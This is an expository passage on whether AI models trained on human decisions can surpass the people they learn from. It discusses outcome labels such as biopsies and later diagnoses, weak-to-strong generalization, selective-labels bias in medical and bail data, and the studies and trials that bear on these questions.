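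The system beat the average player, but Gombolay and colleagues did not compare it with the best player or with players deciding together. The comparison also favoured the system because it learned only from games in which the player had saved the ship, while the human average included games that went badly. The researchers used outcomes to choose the training games, so they did not test pure imitation.

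A separate experiment with a simulated scheduling expert is better evidence that such a system can remove random errors. The expert chose a wrong task 20% of the time. After learning from 15 of the expert's schedules, the model still averaged at least 90% both at recognising the right task to schedule and at recognising when to schedule nothing.

The same method learned from seven nurses who managed beds and staff in a simulated maternity ward. Fifteen other nurses then accepted 114 of the 129 suggestions that the system rated highly, and rejected 112 of the 127 poor ones that it offered deliberately. This shows that the system had learned what nurses consider sensible, but not that patients would do better than under the nurses' own decisions. The nurses rejected some suggestions because nobody had told the system that only one room had heart-monitoring equipment.

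### Sharing the habits of the best agents

The best-known workplace study of such an assistant is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could use, change or ignore them.

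Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, from 2023, the gain for novices and less skilled agents was 34%.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, along with information about which conversations had gone well and which agents were top performers. Agents who used it did as well after two months in the job as unassisted agents did after more than six.

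The study shows that an assistant can raise the average worker's performance, but because the assistant never handled the chats alone, the study doesn't show that it was better than the average agent, the best agent or a group of agents working together. The training data also included results, so the study can't show how much imitation alone would have achieved.

### When the model already knows more than its teacher

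The routes described so far rely on skill found somewhere in the recorded decisions. A modern model may also draw on knowledge from earlier training on other data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on a task, had it label new cases, and used those labels, including the mistakes, to train a much larger model.

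They measured how far the larger model got towards the result it would have reached with correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the first student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the teacher and the second student, or 50%.

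On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered more when the training also reinforced its own confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Each student had a single teacher, so these experiments show that a model can outperform its teacher, but they don't test whether it can outperform the best member of a team or the team's combined judgment.

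In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved that under certain conditions the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. For example, if the teacher's average squared error is 0.10 and the average squared difference between the two is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. One condition is that the student can represent the right answer using what it learned before. Otherwise, the student may disagree with the teacher only because it is wrong in a different way.

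*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that student models gain more when their knowledge differs from their teachers'. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, which could make such gains harder to obtain.

Burns and colleagues noted that future models might copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's, because they have seen so much human writing. A model that had already learned to recognise pink melanomas might flag them even where the doctors' labels missed them. A model whose earlier training also came from doctors who overlooked them would not have this advantage.

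## Training on medical outcomes instead of doctors' opinions

Suppose the skin clinic biopsies all 1,000 lesions, including the 830 that its doctors cleared. A doctor removes some or all of each lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue. The developers then replace the doctor's decision on each lesion in the training set with the pathologist's finding. Assume for now that the pathologist is always right.

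This changes 110 of the 1,000 labels. The 20 melanomas that the doctors missed go from "clear" to "melanoma", and the 90 harmless lesions that they flagged go from "flag" to "harmless". The training set now has 100 positive labels instead of 170, and all of them are correct.

Training on outcomes matters most for errors that the doctors share, such as those on the 100 small pink lesions in the earlier example. Biopsy results change 34 of the labels, and the model's estimate rises from 10%, the rate at which the doctors flagged the lesions, to 40%, the true rate of melanoma. The model can learn the pattern even if the doctors haven't noticed it, as long as it is visible in the photographs.

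A 40% chance of melanoma is not yet a suggestion. If the assistant flagged only lesions that were more likely than not to be melanomas, it would clear all 100 pink ones. The clinic has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let m be the harm of missing a melanoma, b the harm of an unnecessary biopsy and p the probability of melanoma. Clearing the lesion causes an average harm of p × m, and flagging it causes (1 − p) × b, so flagging is better when:

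p > b / (b + m)

If missing a melanoma is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The assistant then flags every pink lesion, which finds all 40 melanomas but also leads to 60 unnecessary biopsies.

In practice, no clinic would biopsy every lesion. To find 20 more melanomas, a clinic would have to biopsy 830 lesions that its doctors had cleared, or about 42 for each melanoma. Clinics mostly biopsy the lesions that doctors suspect, so many lesions never get an outcome label.

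### Training, testing and feedback

Developers can train a model on biopsy results, or hold them back to test a finished model. The clinic can also send the results to its doctors so that they learn whether they were right. Each of these uses can happen without the others, though people often confuse them.

Developers could train a model only on doctors' decisions and then test it on lesions with biopsy results. A good score would show that the model recognises melanomas, but not that biopsy results make better training labels, because the model never trained on any. If the developers used biopsy results for both training and testing, they would need different lesions for each.

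Feedback on outcomes can change a doctor's decisions without directly changing the model. A doctor who learns that a pink lesion she cleared was a melanoma may flag the next similar lesion. Her later decisions would then be better training labels, even for a model that only copies her. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought that people might improve too, but they gave no evidence.

Breast-screening programmes already use outcomes to judge how well people read mammograms. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the rate of these cancers a key indicator of a programme's quality. Because the rate measures the whole programme, a radiologist who wanted to learn from it would also need to see which of her own patients later had cancer and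 look at their mammograms again.

### The study behind the 2017 claim

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell claimed that training on biopsy results can produce programs more accurate than doctors. They cited *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), which used biopsies mainly for a purpose other than training.

Esteva and colleagues started with a neural network already trained to recognise everyday objects in about 1.28 million photographs. They then used 127,463 images of skin disease to train it further and check it during development, and kept another 1,942 for the final tests.

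All the test images had biopsy-confirmed labels, but many of the training images came from open online collections that dermatologists had labelled, "not necessarily through biopsy". Esteva and colleagues also had biopsy-confirmed images from Stanford's hospital and two archives, but they don't say how many of these, if any, they used for training. The validation images came from the same set as the training images, and the researchers considered the network's accuracy on the validation images inconclusive because biopsies had not confirmed all the labels.

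For the main comparison, at least 21 dermatologists looked at each of three sets of test images and decided whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. One set contained 33 melanomas and 97 harmless moles. Another showed melanomas and moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that reveals structures below the skin's surface, and the third covered a different group of skin cancers. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three sets. It did better than most of the dermatologists and their average, though the paper's abstract describes its performance as "on par with all tested experts". A later review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, also classed the network's performance as comparable to the dermatologists'.

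The study therefore doesn't support the claim as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell worded it. It shows that a network trained at least partly on dermatologists' opinions could match dermatologists when diagnoses were judged against biopsy results. It doesn't show what biopsy labels add to training, because Esteva and colleagues did not train a second network with different labels. The dermatologists also worked from photographs alone, without the patient's history or the chance to examine the rest of the skin. Other researchers can't repeat the training because the training images are not public.

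Better evidence came after Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had made the claim. *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists* (2019) trained a network on 4,204 images with biopsy-confirmed labels, half of them melanomas, and found that it outperformed dermatologists. Its introduction says that nobody had previously reported a statistically significant improvement over dermatologists. That may overlook a 2018 study in which, according to *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging*, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with an average of 0.79 for 58 dermatologists.

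### The same images with two sets of labels

To find out what biopsy labels add, developers need to train the same kind of network twice on the same images, changing only the labels. Hekler, Kather and colleagues did this with images of 402 melanomas and 402 harmless moles in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (2020).

Every image had a biopsy result. Hekler and colleagues also sent the images to dermatologists at nine German university hospitals, and an average of 21 dermatologists judged each one. The majority opinion became the image's second label. These second labels were wrong for 141 of the melanomas and 136 of the moles, or 34% of all the images.

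The researchers trained networks on each set of labels and tested them on images they had left out of training, 384 in total. They scored every network against both the majority opinion and the biopsies:

| | Agreement with the doctors' majority | Accuracy against biopsies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the majority opinion | 75.0% | 64.2% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
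| Network trained on biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| The doctors' majority | 100% | 65.1% | 71.8% | 58.7% |

Sensitivity and specificity are measured against the biopsies. By that measure, the network that learned from the majority opinion did almost as well as the majority. The network that learned from biopsies classified 37 more of the 384 images correctly, and it beat the dermatologists' pooled judgment, which is harder to beat than the average dermatologist.

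A developer who tested only for agreement with the dermatologists would have chosen the worse network. Hekler and colleagues think the network trained on opinions may have learned the dermatologists' systematic errors. That fits its results, since it predicted the dermatologists' opinions better than it recognised melanomas.

The experiment was small and used only one type of network. Its images were also harder than a clinic's usual cases, because doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. That partly explains why the majority was wrong so often. In the earlier retinopathy experiment, where far fewer labels were wrong, correcting them made little difference. Outcome labels therefore help more when people are often wrong about the training cases. Biopsies of moles that any dermatologist can recognise as harmless would add very little.

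### Skin cancer AI with real patients

Most comparisons of AI and dermatologists, including all of those above, used stored images that somebody had selected. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed studies that assessed lesions as patients came to the clinic. They found 11 that met their criteria, with these average results:

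| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (9 studies) | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| AI alone (5 studies) | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Dermatologists with AI (1 study) | 91.9% | 83.7% |

At the rates in the first two rows, AI would find 81 melanomas among the clinic's 1,000 lesions and dermatologists would find 79. AI would correctly clear 680 harmless lesions and dermatologists 678. These differences are far too small to mean anything, given that AI's sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100% across the studies. The impressive-looking result in the bottom row comes from a single study with only 38 melanomas.

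Three studies compared dermatologists and AI in the same clinical setting. In all three, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In the study that also tested dermatologists with AI, AI alone had a specificity of 88.9% and a sensitivity of 81.6%, compared with 72.1% and 84.2% for the dermatologists. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that dermatologists are cautious and recommend a biopsy when in doubt. If so, part of the difference comes from their threshold for recommending a biopsy rather than their ability to recognise melanoma. A dermatologist willing to miss a few more melanomas could also avoid many unnecessary biopsies.

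Nine of the review's 11 studies included only suspicious or pigmented lesions, so their results may not apply to everything a dermatologist sees. The studies of AI appeared between 2021 and 2023, and newer systems may do better. The review also doesn't group the systems by the labels they trained on, so it doesn't show whether biopsy labels helped any of them. It does show that the advantage over doctors found in many studies of stored images has not yet appeared reliably in clinics.

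### Mammograms and later diagnoses

Breast screening is a useful source of outcome labels because the programme invites the same women again and hospitals record the cancers diagnosed between screenings. A mammogram that two radiologists considered normal can therefore get the label "cancer" a year or two later.

McKinney and colleagues (2020) used such labels in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. They counted a mammogram as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer during the following years, whether or not radiologists had suspected anything. Compared with the radiologists' original decisions, the system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points on American mammograms and 1.2 points on British ones, and reduced missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The study used stored mammograms. Like Esteva and colleagues, the researchers did not train a second version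 on radiologists' opinions for comparison.

There is other evidence that mammograms can contain signs of cancer that radiologists overlook or dismiss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. For about 45% of the interval cancers (those found between a clear screening and the next one), two versions of a commercial program had each given the mammogram the highest risk score, 10 out of 10. Many healthy women also get that score, so a hospital could not simply recall everyone who has it.

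A randomised trial called MASAI tested the older of these two versions in Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, the program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

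| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference could be due to chance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to show only that AI would not increase the rate by 20% or more, and the trial did show that.

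MASAI is strong evidence about screening with this program, but it isn't direct evidence about the source of training labels, because it compared radiologists with and without the program, judging both groups by later diagnoses. The results may not carry over to other programs or countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined earlier studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found an average AUC of about 0.89, but estimated that it could range from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. England started a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

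### When pathologists disagree

So far the pathologist has always been right. In reality, pathologists disagree about some lesions.

Melanocytic lesions, which include both moles and melanomas, range from clearly harmless to clearly malignant. Pathologists mostly agree about the two ends of this range. Severely abnormal moles and very thin melanomas fall in the middle. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* cites research by the M-PATH group in which pathologists agreed on only 50% of these middle cases. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls the microscope diagnosis a "14-karat gold standard", meaning that it is a quite imperfect one.

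Second opinions also show how much a diagnosis can depend on who makes it. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* describes 121 melanocytic lesions that pathologists had already diagnosed elsewhere. Two specialists at a melanoma centre re-examined the tissue, and their diagnosis differed in some way in 68 cases. It was radically different in a quarter of the 121, and in those cases the first pathologist was about as likely to have overestimated the lesion's seriousness as to have underestimated it. The specialists changed five diagnoses from harmless mole to melanoma. These referral cases were probably more difficult than average, so the figures don't give an error rate for ordinary biopsies.

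Even a low error rate can affect the labels for a rare disease. Suppose the clinic's pathologist recognises 95 of the 100 melanomas and mistakes 2% of the 900 harmless lesions for melanoma. The training set then has 113 lesions labelled "melanoma", and 18 of them are harmless. A system that was always right would seem to have a sensitivity of only 84% when tested against these labels, because its correct answers on those 18 would count as misses. Still, the pathologist's labels contain 23 errors, compared with 110 in the doctors' decisions, so the developers would be much better off with the biopsies.

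Developers can reduce random errors by asking several pathologists. *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions* trained a model to read images of tissue, and a panel of three specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 240 biopsies. The study calls these diagnoses the ground truth, but they are still human labels, like the adjudicated grades for retinal photographs. The model is learning to make the pathologist's diagnosis, so an outcome label would have to come from somewhere else, such as whether the cancer later spread.

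The pathologist's finding may not be fully independent of the dermatologist's opinion either. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues point out that in routine practice pathologists usually know what the dermatologist thought, and nine of the 11 studies in their review don't report whether the pathologists knew. If a note saying "probably melanoma" influences the pathologist's diagnosis of a borderline lesion, the outcome label partly reflects the dermatologist's opinion.

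Diagnostic standards can also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which researchers re-examined tissue from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They classified about a third of the lesions once called abnormal moles as melanomas, because pathologists had begun to use the word "melanoma" more broadly. A model trained on decades of stored biopsies with their original diagnoses would learn a mixture of old and new definitions.

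### Cancers that would never have caused harm

A broader definition can lead to *overdiagnosis*, the diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. The pathologist correctly finds that the cells meet the accepted definition of cancer, but the cancer would have grown so slowly, if at all, that the patient would have died of something else without noticing it. She goes through unnecessary surgery and perhaps years of worry.

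This limits what a model can learn from biopsies. The label records whether the tissue counts as cancer, but patients care whether it will harm them. A model that learns to find every lesion a pathologist would call melanoma will also find those that would never cause harm, and a test against biopsy results will count each of them as a success.

Developers can't solve the problem by relabelling individual cases. Once a surgeon removes a small melanoma, nobody can find out what it would have done if left alone, so researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis across groups. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser et al., 2022) estimates that about 15% of the cancers found when women have a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74 are overdiagnosed.

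The MASAI results show why this matters for judging an assistant. Sensitivity in a screening trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the increase in sensitivity therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening, which would have raised it equally whether they were harmless or dangerous.

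Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group. The corresponding cancers in the control group may turn up at later screenings, which would mean that AI found them earlier. Some may never turn up, which would point to overdiagnosis. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours earlier detection as the explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early can save lives, but we would also expect a cancer that was never going to grow to be small, so the panel's argument doesn't settle the matter. Comparing the two groups over several more screening rounds would be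 more informative.

### Pain as a label for knee X-rays

In the cancer studies, the outcome label and the doctor's decision concern the same disease. But *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) used an outcome that differs from what doctors usually assess.

The study was about osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually deteriorates. Radiologists grade the damage on X-rays using a standard scale, but the grades often fail to explain how much pain a patient has. In the United States, patients from disadvantaged groups report more pain than others, and much of the difference remains when researchers compare people with the same grade. The causes may lie outside the knee, for example in stress, or the X-rays may show sources of pain that the scale leaves out.

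Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial difference in pain, compared with 9% for radiologists' grades. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

A network that copied the radiologists' grades perfectly would also have explained 9%. The scale, which may not cover everything in a knee that causes pain, limited the grades more than careless grading did. A panel of radiologists who applied the scale flawlessly would have had the same problem.

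The network learned to predict pain, so the result doesn't show that it measures joint damage better than radiologists do. Pain also depends on sleep, mood, medication and how active someone is, so two people with identical knees can report different amounts of it. The network's predictions alone don't show whether it learned signs of unrecognised damage or features of the X-ray, such as those related to body weight, that correlate with pain for other reasons.

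Reported pain is an unusual outcome label because it is also a person's judgment. Unlike a radiologist judging whether a joint is damaged, a patient can hardly be wrong about whether her knee hurts. The secretary who used CAP likewise could not be wrong about which meeting time she wanted. The patient's report is therefore the right label for a model that predicts pain. A surgeon considering a knee replacement also needs to know about the damage, since operating on the joint will do little for pain that comes from somewhere else.

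## When outcomes are known only for the cases people followed up

In practice, the skin clinic biopsies only the lesions that its doctors flag, so 170 of the 1,000 lesions get a biopsy result and the other 830 do not. Developers who train on these results face the problem of *selective labels*, where outcome labels exist only for cases that a person chose to test, treat or release.

Medical statisticians have long studied the same problem, which they call *verification bias*. It distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

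### What 170 biopsies leave out

The clinic's developers could train and test on the 170 biopsied lesions alone, or they could keep all 1,000 and assume that the 830 cleared ones were harmless. Both choices give a false picture:

| | Biopsies of all 1,000 | The 170 flagged lesions only | Cleared lesions assumed harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of melanomas | 10% | 47% | 8% |
| Doctors' apparent sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 100% |
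| Doctors' apparent specificity | 90% | 0% | 90.2% |

Only lesions that the doctors flagged have biopsy results, so the outcome data leave out the 20 melanomas they missed. In those data, the doctors seem to have missed no melanomas and cleared no harmless lesions.

Assuming that cleared lesions are harmless mislabels only 20 lesions in 1,000, but those 20 are a fifth of all the melanomas. A perfect system would flag all 20, and a test against these labels would count them as false alarms.

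The effect on one kind of lesion can be much larger. In the earlier set of 100 small pink lesions, 40 were melanomas, and the doctors flagged 10 lesions, 8 of them melanomas. A model trained only on the biopsied lesions will estimate an 80% chance of melanoma for the next one. A model trained on all 100, with the cleared lesions labelled harmless, will estimate 8%, which is even lower than the 10% it would learn by copying the doctors.

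More data of the same kind doesn't help. With ten times as many patients, the clinic would have 1,700 biopsy results, of which 47% would still be melanomas, and none of the 200 missed melanomas would be among them. The model would only become more certain of its 80%. In symbols, training on biopsied lesions leads towards

P(melanoma | photograph, biopsied)

while the clinic needs

P(melanoma | photograph)

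The two are equal if, among lesions that look alike to the model, the doctors' choice of which to biopsy is unrelated to which are melanomas. But doctors try to biopsy the lesions that are more likely to be melanomas.

### Models that rank patients backwards

The damage can be worse when doctors choose whom to test using facts that the model never receives. In the earlier example, 100 lesions looked alike in photographs, and 30 of them had grown in the last month and were melanomas. Suppose all 100 look harmless, and the doctors biopsy only those 30 because the patients told them about the growth. Every biopsied lesion with this appearance is then a melanoma, so a model trained on the results will learn that such lesions are extremely dangerous, and may rank them above lesions that look alarming.

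Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some blockages of the heart's arteries change the ECG in characteristic ways. But unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but blood tests show no muscle damage, can occur with a normal ECG. To find a blockage, doctors use cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure in which they inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays. In their hospital data, 2,157 patients had catheterisation, and 42,671 had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

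The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. On catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no comparable label, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted serious heart events, including death, over the next 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means that patients the models rated as safer tended to do worse.

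Schubert and colleagues also trained separate models for different conditions, using data from a hospital in Chongqing where every patient had undergone the procedure. They then tried these models on the same untested patients. The model for suddenly blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Serious events occurred in 5.7% of the tenth of patients with its highest scores and 34.3% of the tenth with its lowest.

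People die within 30 days for many reasons, so these events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis and may account for part of the reversal. The pattern across conditions is also not fully consistent. The model for one type of heart attack, which can also occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.680. In simulations, where Schubert and colleagues knew every probability, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and some of the disease was also invisible to the model.

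In the simulation, they also tried a standard correction that gives more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. It failed when the weights were based only on information available to the model, but worked when they were based on each patient's true probability of being tested, which also depended on the hidden facts. A hospital doesn't normally know that probability, but it can create a group of patients for whom it does.

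### Biopsying a random sample

Suppose the clinic biopsies a random 1 in 20 of the 830 cleared lesions. That adds about 42 biopsies, which on average find one of the 20 missed melanomas. Each sampled lesion represents 20 cleared ones, so the developers give it a weight of 20 in training and testing. The one melanoma then counts as 20, and adding the 80 flagged melanomas gives the correct total of 100.

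This estimate is right only on average. More than a third of such samples would contain no missed melanomas, giving an estimate of zero, and a sample with two would give an estimate of 40. With 20,000 lesions instead of 1,000, the sample would contain about 20 of 400 missed melanomas, and the estimate would typically be within about 90 of the true number.

The clinic can learn more from the same number of biopsies by sampling some kinds of lesions at a higher rate. For example, it could biopsy half of the lesions that the doctor cleared but the model rates as risky, giving each result a weight of 2, and 1 in 50 of the other cleared lesions, giving each result a weight of 50. In a related approach, *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out how far the missing outcomes could change a claim about a model's worst errors, then ranks possible follow-ups by how much of that doubt each would remove for its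 cost.

Random follow-up needs few assumptions. The clinic must know each lesion's chance of selection, every kind of lesion must have some chance, and the selected patients must agree. If patients with worrying symptoms agree more often than others, the bias returns. The main difficulty is ethical, because the clinic would be cutting into people their doctors consider healthy. It could instead invite them back for a second examination, which is easier to justify but gives a less reliable label. A court would find it even harder to defend releasing defendants by lottery.

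Follow-up of this kind becomes more important if a model makes the decisions itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a decision-maker, such as a lender, who sees an outcome only when the model's score is above a threshold. If the model gives low scores to a group of creditworthy applicants, the lender rejects them all and has no repayment data from them to correct the next version.

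### Waiting for later diagnoses

The clinic could also wait for later diagnoses. A melanoma that a doctor cleared may grow until another doctor diagnoses it, and the developers can then correct the label on the original photograph. Breast-screening programmes do this when they record interval cancers. This method requires no extra biopsies, and the corrected labels come from patients whom the doctors sent home.

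This assumes that a missed disease will become apparent within the waiting period and that the clinic will hear about it. A patient who moves away and has her melanoma removed elsewhere will look healthy in the clinic's records. No waiting period is ideal either, because many missed melanomas will still be undiagnosed after six months, while after ten years a lesion that was harmless in the photograph may have become cancerous.

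Sometimes a decision makes the outcome impossible to learn, however long we wait. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody can find out whether she would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery when treatment decisions hide some of the outcomes. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which have the same weaknesses as other human labels.

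### Strict and lenient decision-makers

People differ in whom they test or release, so a case without an outcome label might have had one if someone else had decided it. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences to compare an algorithm with judges.

Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge releases 80 of every 100, and 15 fail to return. To test an algorithm, researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and have the algorithm pick the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if to jail them. According to court records, 6 of those 10 failed to return. Of the remaining 80, 12 failed to return, compared with 15 of the 80 the strict judge released.

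This method, called contraction, doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the algorithm chooses only among people whom the lenient judge released. It does require that cases be assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge handled mostly minor offences, her defendants would return to court more often no matter who chose which ones to release. The method also can't test releasing more people than the most lenient judge does, or releasing someone whom she jailed. In the clinic, the most useful doctor for this comparison would be the one who orders the most biopsies.

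### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known comparison of this kind. It uses the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether each defendant would wait for trial in jail or at liberty. In the study, "crime" mainly means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

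Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict this risk from facts in the record, such as the charge and previous convictions. They then used the differences between judges to test whether stricter judges, who jail more people than lenient ones, chose the right additional defendants to jail. If the stricter judges had selected these defendants by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48.2% as many of them, or a reduction 75.8% larger by jailing the same number.

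The researchers also estimated what would happen if the algorithm ranked all defendants, including those the judges had jailed:

| | Worst case | Best estimate of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less crime, with the same share of defendants in jail | 14.4% | 24.7% |
| Fewer defendants in jail, with the same amount of crime | 18.5% | 41.9% |

The larger figures depend on jailed defendants behaving like released defendants with similar records. They might not, because judges learn things that never reach the record. A defendant may threaten a witness in the courtroom, or his family may come and promise to bring him back. If judges use such facts well, the people they jail are more dangerous than their records suggest, and an algorithm that released them would do worse than predicted.

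The worst-case figures answer this objection because they are calculated, in effect, as if every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Even then, the algorithm does better than the judges, because it would also jail some high-risk defendants whom the judges released, and the records show what those people did. The calculation again depends on the random assignment of cases to judges.

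It doesn't answer the separate objection that judges may have other aims. A judge might release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose his job or whose children would have nobody else to look after them. An algorithm that predicts only failure to appear would count that decision as a mistake. The gains are also simulated, and they assume that courts follow the algorithm exactly, which real judges might not do.

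D'Amour's (2025) *PNAS* commentary, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies and improves on the informal methods used for such evaluations. They too demonstrated their methods in a criminal justice setting.

### Training on the differences between doctors

Contraction uses the differences between decision-makers to test a finished algorithm, while *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses them to train one. It treats which decision-maker gets a case as an *instrumental variable*, which here means something that affects whether the case gets a label but has no connection to the true answer.

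Suppose two of the clinic's doctors receive similar patients at random. For a certain kind of lesion, Dr Adams biopsies 10 of every 100 and finds 6 melanomas, while Dr Brown biopsies 30 of every 100 and finds 10. Dr Brown's 20 additional biopsies find 4 additional melanomas, which gives an estimate for all lesions of this kind:

(10 − 6) / (30 − 10) = 20%

A model could learn this estimate for each kind of lesion instead of the share of melanomas among biopsied lesions, which is 40% for the two doctors combined. But the estimate is correct only if the additional lesions that Dr Brown biopsies are, on average, as risky as all lesions of that kind. This is doubtful in the example. Dr Adams found melanoma in 60% of her biopsies, so both doctors probably start with the most suspicious lesions, and the lesions that neither would biopsy are probably safer than the rest.

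Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, so they also work out what can be concluded from the data without it. Dr Brown found 10 melanomas and left 70 lesions unbiopsied. The true rate is 10% if none of the 70 are melanomas and 80% if all of them are. The method then trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case within that range. A range this wide gives little guidance about individual patients, but it narrows when at least one doctor biopsies most lesions of a given kind.

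*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If the decision-maker may have used facts missing from the record, the data give only a range of possible answers. An exact answer requires assuming that the recorded facts explain which cases got labels and that every kind of case had some chance of getting one.

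### Who gets tested for a heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer combined later outcomes with differences between staff to study whether emergency doctors test the right patients for a blocked heart artery. A missed blockage can kill, but its symptoms can resemble acid reflux, and the tests are expensive and sometimes risky.

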